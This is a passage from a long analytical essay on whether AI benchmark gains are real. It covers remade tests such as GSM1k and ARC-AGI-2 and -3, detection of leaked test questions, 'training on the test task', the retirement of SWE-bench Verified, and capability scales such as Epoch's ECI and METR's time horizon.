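The ImageNet remake mainly tested for the effects of repeated tuning. Language models raise the further problem of leaked questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a remake of the GSM8K test of school word problems. The remake cost about $180,000.

The question writers used no language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

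Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder. Two language models trained before GSM8K appeared also each did about equally well on both tests. That last check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, got fewer than 1% of the problems right on either test, too few to show whether one test is harder.

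The largest fall in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Of 63 models, 17 fell by more than chance would easily explain and two rose by that much, while the leading models of the time scored nearly the same on both tests. Some models' rankings also changed. Math-Shepherd, a version of the small model Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, scored 2 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K but 7 points lower on GSM1k.

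The published scores also make it possible to calculate how much of each gain survived.

| Weaker and stronger model | Old test | Remake | Gain kept in points | Gain kept in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet, PNASNet | 56.5%, 82.9% | 44.0%, 72.2% | 107% | 91% |
| GSM8K: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | 76.0%, 93.1% | 75.0%, 92.9% | 105% | 102% |
| GSM8K: Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | 32.4%, 56.6% | 27.4%, 50.4% | 95% | 99% |
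| GSM8K: Mistral 7B, Math-Shepherd | 39.1%, 82.6% | 36.4%, 75.4% | 90% | 84% |

Scores can fall on a new test even when most of the measured progress was real, as happened with Microsoft's Phi models. Zhang and colleagues list the family among those that were systematically overfitted to GSM8K, and both models in the table lost 5 to 6 points. Because they lost about the same amount, the progress from one to the other was almost entirely real. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest falls but kept most of its gain over Mistral 7B. That gain shrank by 4.5 points, which is within the margin of error if the analysis ignores pairing.

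How much a single model's score falls on the new test also depends on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples in the prompt, Phi-2's fall shrank from 6.3 points to 3.4. A DeepSeek mathematics model went from scoring 3 points higher on the new test to scoring 6 points lower, while its GSM8K score jumped from 19% to 76%. The overall pattern across model families was similar with both prompts, so it is better evidence than any one model's result.

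GSM1k can't show whether today's trends are real. The strongest models in the study already scored above 90%, and the team had promised to publish the questions by June 2025 at the latest. Models trained after publication may have seen the questions, as with any older public test.

### Successor tests in 2025 and 2026

Many newer tests are deliberately harder than the ones they replace, which makes it difficult to calculate how much of a gain on the old test is retained on the new one. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver has to work out from a few examples the rule for changing coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format and made the rules more complex. OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first test and 3.0% on the second. The winning program from a 2020 competition scored 17.0% and 1.6%.

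Measured in percentage points, o3's gain over the 2020 program is only 4% as large on the new test as on the old one. In log-odds, it is 38% as large. Neither figure means much, because Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise, and the difference between the two scores on the new test, 1.6% and 3.0%, is less than two puzzles out of 120. The new test was too hard for the models of May 2025, so the results don't show whether the newer ones had kept their lead.

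A broader survey has the same limitation. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Deveci and Ataman conclude that new benchmarks usually "reset" performance, and they suggest that apparent reasoning ability owes more to test design and earlier exposure than to mastery of reasoning. But they acknowledge that harder questions could also cause a reset. Their evidence is mostly about the fall in scores, so we can't tell from it how much of newer models' lead was specific to the old tests.

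By late 2026, scores on the ARC tests spanned a much wider range. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6%. The two models are 1 point apart on the first test and almost 28 points apart on the third. Saturation hides part of the difference on ARC-AGI-1, where the best models score 98.5%. Developers may also have trained heavily on grid puzzles and less on games. Both models came out long after the two grid-puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so neither test is a later-built check on them, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

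### When older models meet newer material

A later-built test can also exaggerate progress. If its questions concern recent events or the newest software, an older model will do worse because it was trained before they existed. The newer model then gains a larger lead without being better at reasoning. If evaluators always use fresh questions, a chart of the scores could slope upward even if every model would have scored the same on material from its own time.

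This effect is very large for factual questions. In the LLMLagBench results described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to zero on questions about events after the last drop in its knowledge. The effect should be tiny for GSM1k, which needs only the four operations of arithmetic, and for ARC puzzles, which avoid language and cultural knowledge. Programming falls between the two, because the basic methods last but the software libraries keep changing.

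Test builders can limit the problem by sorting questions according to how recent the required knowledge is. Suppose the two models score 60% and 80% on the old test and 50% and 80% on the new one. The newer model's lead grows from 20 points to 30, a retained gain of 150%. Half of the new questions require only knowledge from before the older model's training cutoff, and on those the models score 60% and 80%. On the other half they score 40% and 80%. The retained gain on the first half is 100%, and the extra 10 points in the overall lead come from the older model's earlier cutoff.

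Cars and mobile phones had changed a lot since the original datasets were made, so Recht and colleagues built their new test only from Flickr images uploaded at about the same time as the original ones. The new test therefore showed objects from about the same period as the models' training images.

Up-to-date knowledge is a good reason to prefer a newer model, since people who use a model in 2026 need it to know about 2026. But a trend meant to show growing ability should exclude gains that come only from newer training text. Otherwise, a developer who retrained the same design every year on fresh text, with no other change, would appear to make steady progress on such a test.

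Ageing can only widen a newer model's lead, so it cannot explain a lead that shrinks on new material. In that case, the true loss may be larger than the measured one. If the lead holds, ageing may be offsetting a loss, and the builder needs to check the questions that require no recent knowledge.

### Questions chosen because current models fail them

Builders who want a test to last often discard the questions that current models can answer. This distorts any comparison that includes those models. Suppose models A and B are equally able, and each answers 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, including 350 that both get right. The builder discards every question that A got right. A then scores 0% on the remaining 500 questions, while B scores 30% because it answered 150 of them correctly.

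If A is last year's model and B is this year's, a chart will show a 30-point rise even though the two models are equally able. If A is the newer model, it will seem to have fallen behind its predecessor, and an investigator might wrongly blame leaked answers on the old test. Running A again can create another false gain, because language models often vary their answers from run to run and A will get some of the questions it missed right the second time.

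The simplest remedy is to select test items without using the models being compared. Selection for GSM1k and the new ImageNet relied on human judgements. If a builder has to filter with models, those models should be left out of the comparison, but this only partly solves the problem because closely related models probably make many of the same mistakes.

ARC-AGI-2 also used people to select its puzzles. Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it, and they balanced the test sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 point. But they still designed the benchmark to be hard for existing AI methods, following the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI". They tried to exclude puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Competitors in 2020 had together solved 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles,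 mostly by such searches, so the change put the older search programs at a particular disadvantage.

Low first scores are partly an intended result of such a design, so they are poor evidence that earlier progress was false. The pattern that Deveci and Ataman found is also poor evidence of this. People write new tests to replace solved ones, so unsolved tests would be mostly recent even if all the progress on older tests were real.

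### From under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3

Selecting tasks that current models fail is less of a problem when measuring a later rise in scores, because all the models take the same test. Scores from before developers could prepare for the test are then important. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its test of that name, reports the first results on the test's semi-private games, from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. People could solve all the games.

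The best scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's results page lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the Fable figure apparently also comes from a richer set-up, so neither is comparable with the March scores.

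Without the March scores, an outsider looking at the test in November would see only that the best models do well. That result could come from general ability or from months of practice on similar games. The March scores show how models did before the finished test was public and provide a baseline for later models.

The standard set-up changed slightly between the earlier and later tests. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt is unlikely to explain a rise of almost 80 points, but it makes the early part of the trend less certain.

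The scoring rule also makes the rise look steeper. For each level that a model finishes, the score is roughly

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a typical successful person gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. A model that already finishes every level with four times the human number of actions would go from about 6% to 100% if it became four times as efficient. A modest advance in finding the rules of a game can produce a very large jump in the score.

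Some models also had abilities that the first scores did not show. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using other public games. On a different game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, as described earlier, also scored far higher with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves. A later model could therefore have gained many points by learning a few good habits for this kind of game.

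The rise may mean that models became much better at working out unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize takes this view of Opus 5, which turned puzzles into algebraic notation and solved five public games that no model had solved before. With OpenAI's own memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough to do well on the private ones.

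The scores of Anthropic's Fable-class models may be the best evidence for this reading. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts them at around 20%, citing ARC Prize. Fable 5 has a stated training cutoff of January 2026, two months before the test came out, so most of that score is hard to attribute to practice on the published games. However, the 20% was apparently not an official leaderboard score, since The Decoder also gives 7.8% as the record before Opus 5. Developers also had some chance to prepare, because ARC Prize had already described its plan for interactive games by January.

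Alternatively, developers may have trained their models for this type of game. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. The older ARC tests show that keeping questions hidden does not prevent such training. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in an ARC puzzle although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. They conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell how much this had helped or whether it was intentional.

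Results on a different set of games partly support this second reading. Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre.

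Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were also broad but much smaller. The two researchers therefore seem to agree that Opus 5 really improved, but it is still unclear how much of its jump on ARC-AGI-3 would carry over to other games. Comparing the two scores can't reliably show how much of the gain carried over, because the tests differ in more than their questions and ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency measure.

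A better test would run Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 under the same set-up on private games written after the November models were trained. The games would need enough easy levels for Opus 4.6 to score well above zero, because otherwise its score would again be too low to measure how far ahead the newer model is.

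## Telling leaked answers from practice on the task type

GSM1k, a remake of the school word-problem test GSM8K, keeps the original's format, so memorised answers are useless on it but practice on similar problems still helps. Two findings can therefore both be true. Stronger models kept almost all of their lead over weaker ones on GSM1k. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that newer models' lead over older ones on GSM8K, at equal training compute, vanished once every model had practised similar problems.

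Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such practice "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about a test to choose training data, even without drills. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier on the scores and uses the classifier to select pretraining text from the whole collection. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the questions, so a developer can steer training towards a test without leaking any of it.

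### Searching the training data

The most direct check for leaks is to look for the test's questions in the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders can run such a search only if the developer publishes its training data.

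Comparing meanings can catch reworded questions that a text search misses. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on reworded or equivalent versions of test questions "soft contamination". They looked for it in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, searching all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar content close together, and found the closest matches for each test question. They then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the matching training example would be enough to solve the test question.

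They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the CodeForces programming contests. They then tried the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents, and all the filters together removed 11% of those for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. They also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, was in the reinforcement learning data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

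The MBPP result is weaker evidence of a leak than it may seem, because many MBPP problems are very basic. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which almost any large collection of Python code will include. A developer would have to exclude much of ordinary programming from the training data to avoid every equivalent. An equivalent of a hard contest problem is better evidence of a leak, but easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have equivalents. The search skipped 99% of the pretraining data, so the true number of equivalents is probably higher.

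### Asking a model to complete hidden text

When a model's training data is secret, one way outsiders can test what it has memorized is to show it part of a test question and ask for the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of them, which it could hardly have done by guessing.

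A test that hides only a small piece of a question is easier to misread. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid a wrong answer option or a single word in 513 MMLU questions. They counted a question as memorised if a model recovered the word or at least half of the option, and six models met that criterion on 72.5% of the questions on average. But the baseline for the missing word was a random guess from the whole vocabulary, and a missing word can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14% of cases, which is better evidence of a leak, although some wrong options can also be predicted from the other three.

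*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter test on base models, which have had little or no post-training. After answering a question in a prompt of solved examples, a base model tends to continue with more questions in the same style. The researchers let four public base models do this on 20 benchmarks. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer, when no part of it was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, another test of short programs, together with their reference solutions and a typo. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and 0.8%, so exposure varies widely between developers.

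Even this strict test can produce false positives. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write its twin without having memorised it. The test flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models. Missed leaks are more common, because a model can benefit from a leaked question without reciting it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that fine-tuning on benchmark questions raised one model's scores by an average of 8.8 points more than clean fine-tuning did, and that detectors miss much of this contamination.

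### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Partly because of evidence like this, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, to measure progress. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes it to flawed problems and leaks. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name, and others checked for features, that the task description did not mention.

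These faults make leaked answers more useful. About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If none of them can be solved fairly, a model without leaked answers can score at most 84%, while one that remembers the original fix can score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option from the software's later release notes that the hidden tests required but the task did not. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. But earlier models may have solved some of them too, so they don't necessarily explain that rise.

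OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked that its questions had not revealed too much.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the test no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. The leaks are clear, but this conclusion is stronger than the published evidence supports, because OpenAI does not report what share of the problems each model remembered or how each model scored on the rest. Dropping the test was still reasonable, since nobody could tell how much of a two-point gain came from memory. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, for which the same questioning found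 fewer and milder leaks.

### Giving leaked questions no credit

Once an evaluator knows which questions leaked, they need to correct the scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this by giving models no credit for leaked questions, which moves ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from first to last among the four models.

That rule also removes credit for questions the model could have solved unaided, and the published figures suggest this effect is very large. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only about 20% of the questions showed no leak, so the model solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. On HumanEval, the corrected score is 3.7%, even though the model solved every problem that showed no leak.

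A better correction would score models only on the questions that leaked to none of them. Scores would still be too high if some leaks went undetected, and the remaining questions might be easier or harder than the excluded ones. This correction also can't separate practice on the task type from wider ability. ERNIE solved 86% of the apparently clean GSM8K questions, perhaps because it is good at arithmetic reasoning, had studied thousands of similar problems, or had seen those questions too.

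### Changing the format of a question

An evaluator can check for practice on the task type by keeping a test's questions and changing their format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually score both by completion, which means measuring how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Scored this way, models trained after November 2023 did no better than older ones with the same training compute. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models had a large lead, about as big as their lead on MMLU. MMLU is normally multiple choice, and the newer models' lead on it disappeared when the researchers scored it by completion.

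Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions and answers stayed the same and only the format changed. The newer models were better at multiple choice, but there is little sign that they knew more.

Results are harder to interpret when the task itself changes. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Such falls could come from memorised solutions, from habits learned through practice, or from the altered tasks being harder.

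The same experimenters found more specific signs of a leak on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Practice on similar tasks would not normally teach a model rules that appear only in hidden tests, but some of the rules may be guessable. For a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, and someone who knows choral music might have suggested similar ranges.

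Rewording the questions is the mildest change to a benchmark. Reddy and Karmakar found that six models' accuracy on about 100 MMLU questions fell by 7.0 points on average when the wording referred to key subjects indirectly. The sample is small, and GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on a paraphrased version than on the original, so chance may account for much of the change. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to what guessing would give, which suggests that the test set-up misread its answers.

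### Giving every model equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to remove the effect of practice from a comparison between old and new models. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to describe training methods that could count as practice. To compare the groups at equal compute, they fitted

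accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the pretraining compute, c is the log compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. In the published version of the paper, the difference was now about half a point on each test and not statistically significant.

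To check the method, they fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task type and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Giving the copies and the originals the same additional practice removed that lead too. Practice alone can therefore produce a lead as large as that of the newer models.

The result compares models at equal compute, so it does not show that progress had stopped. Developers were also spending more compute, which still raised scores after equal practice. The estimate is rough. A separate causal analysis attributes 16.8 points of the GSM8K lead to practice and none to other improvements. But the second estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with other improvements worth up to about 6 points.

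The effect of equal practice varied widely across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead removed by equal practice |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97% |
| MMLU | 93% |
| GPQA and MuSR | Nearly all |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 40% |
| MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics test | 33% |
| MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 19% |

GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, are especially informative. The organisers of a public leaderboard chose them partly because they were unlikely to have leaked, since access to GPQA was restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, but the lead disappeared when older and newer models had equal practice on the task type, so choosing fresh or protected questions had not removed the effect of practice.

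After practice, newer models still had a statistically significant lead on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5. They may have been better at those harder questions, or the practice may have been too different from the test. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the experimenters cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The mismatch in format seems to explain part of that lead.

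### Does practice reveal ability or supply it?

These results have two possible explanations. The older models may already have had the ability and lacked only familiarity with the test. Or the fine-tuning may have taught them what the newer models had already learned, in which case the newer models really were more capable before the older ones were fine-tuned.

If practice only reveals ability, a very small amount should be enough. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used a method that needs the correct answer to just one question. They first used reinforcement learning on that question to teach the model the format. The model then answered the test's other questions 32 times each and was rewarded for its most common answer to each, right or wrong. When the model practised on only half of a test, its results were almost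 the same on both halves, so the method was not simply fitting it to particular questions.

A small Llama base model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 before this practice and 40.5% after it. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics had scored 50.0%, and its lead over the base model fell from 49 points to 6. One worked answer cannot teach a model that much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. Variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led their base model by an average of 27 points, and that lead almost disappeared. A variant trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage, which suggests that equal practice does not erase every difference.

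The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because this is the base model that could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each. Practice may have helped it recall leaked answers. Wang and Heckel also took the original scores from other papers but measured the scores after practice themselves, with a limit of 3,072 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which could have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

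A broader study also supports the view that practice reveals ability that models gained in pretraining. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal practice for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between rankings on different benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Base models that were better at predicting text before practice also tended to score higher on the benchmarks afterwards. But the same pattern would appear if practice taught every model new skills and those with better pretraining learned more. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, and still consider direct testing useful for models that are ready to use.

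The other reading is strongest for GSM8K. Training an older model on 600,000 mathematics problems gives it extensive practice in school mathematics, so it is no longer the model that people could use in 2023. If a developer's real advance was to find better training material, giving that material to every model removes the advance from the comparison. The choice of material also affects the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the set.

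The evidence is clearer for MMLU than for GSM8K, because the newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the experimenters changed only the format. It is therefore likely that practice on MMLU mostly revealed knowledge the older models already had. Practice on GSM8K could have revealed existing ability or taught the models something new.

Giving every model equal practice is also hard with today's leading models. Outsiders usually can't fine-tune them freely, and the original study used about 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs even for 56 fairly small models. Developers may have practice material that nobody else can match.

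### When a practised skill counts as improvement

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard practice as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The same argument applies to useful skills, since a company that needs bugs fixed benefits from a model that has practised every common kind of bug fix. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own work, that developers may reasonably aim to train models on all common tasks.

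The argument against counting gains from practice as gains in capability is that people read a capability trend as evidence about tasks that models have not practiced. Skill at choosing between lettered options raises an MMLU score but is of little use outside exams. A gain confined to one format is weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar work, even if it appears on a thousand new questions in that format.

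Testing whether the gain carries over to different tasks that need the same ability should settle the question. Spiesberger and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact or reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark, then testing it on both halves and on a second benchmark meant to measure a similar ability.

| Training material | Score before | Questions used for practice | Other half of the test | Second benchmark |
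|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | TrueDetective: 28.3% to 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1% to 49.5% |
| MBPP, reworded versions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3% to 67.0% |

The other half of each test is a nearly perfect matched remake, with the same builders, format and difficulty. On MuSR, 97% of the gain carried over to it. A later-built test in the same format would therefore have made almost all of the gain look real, although it came only from exposure to 125 questions and their worked answers.

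The second benchmarks are less conclusive. Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR and ZebraLogic results "shallow generalization" because scores rose on new questions but not on the related test. However, Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on TrueDetective before and after, so that test may have been too hard to show a gain. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so it is a poor test of whether skill at logic puzzles carries over.

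Practice on reworded MBPP problems, by contrast, raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the score on MBPP itself. Exact copies of the same problems did not help on HumanEval. Judged by transfer to a second benchmark, practice on the reworded problems made the model better at writing short programs, even though a contamination audit would flag those examples.

A further experiment estimated the effect of soft contamination at more realistic rates. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions when their fine-tuning data included reworded MuSR questions than when it was clean. The experimenters based the rate on MBPP, where they estimated that, for any given question, about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalents. The effect is probably smaller for most tests, because MBPP problems are unusually common in training data, and the search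 had found no equivalents of MuSR questions. The reworded questions also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, because 125 questions had equivalents at once.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are "confounded", not "illusory". They recommend publishing each score alongside one from a related test on which the model does well above chance. The second test must also differ enough from the first. HumanEval and MBPP both test whether a model can write short Python functions, so a gain on both would be little evidence that it can maintain a large program.

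## Putting many benchmarks on one scale and finding a change of pace

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their abilities are near its level of difficulty, so researchers have to combine many benchmarks into one scale to tell whether progress sped up over several years. Two widely cited scales are Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

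The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is the logistic function of a(C − D):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each extra point of capability adds a fixed amount, *a*, to the log-odds of the score.

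A benchmark's slope reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but 13 on ARC-AGI, so the steeper test separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

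Only the scores are observable. A program starts with guesses for every C, D and a, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. It uses no release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

Two models can be compared without having been run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the third model is 6.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 6.9 points below the hard one's, so the new model is about 14 points above the old one. Such links matter because Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark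 pairs.

Adding 10 to every C and D, or doubling them and halving every benchmark's slope, would not change the quality of the fit, so the scale's zero and unit are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two. Because the zero is a convention, it makes no sense to call a model at 150 "15% more capable" than one at 130. The slope ratio, which is the pace after a chosen date divided by the pace before it, does not depend on either convention.

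Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with scores from 264 models, all released since 2023. The scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, public leaderboards and developers' reports. (Anthropic fits its own version, the AECI, largely to internal benchmarks.) Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the best achievable score counts as 100%. The second correction is large for the original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because about 40% of the problems had errors. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI takes the highest, which could slightly favour models that evaluators have run in more ways.

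### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task directly, by timing skilled people who do it. Most of its tasks involve software. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

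A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length should complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be about 24 minutes.

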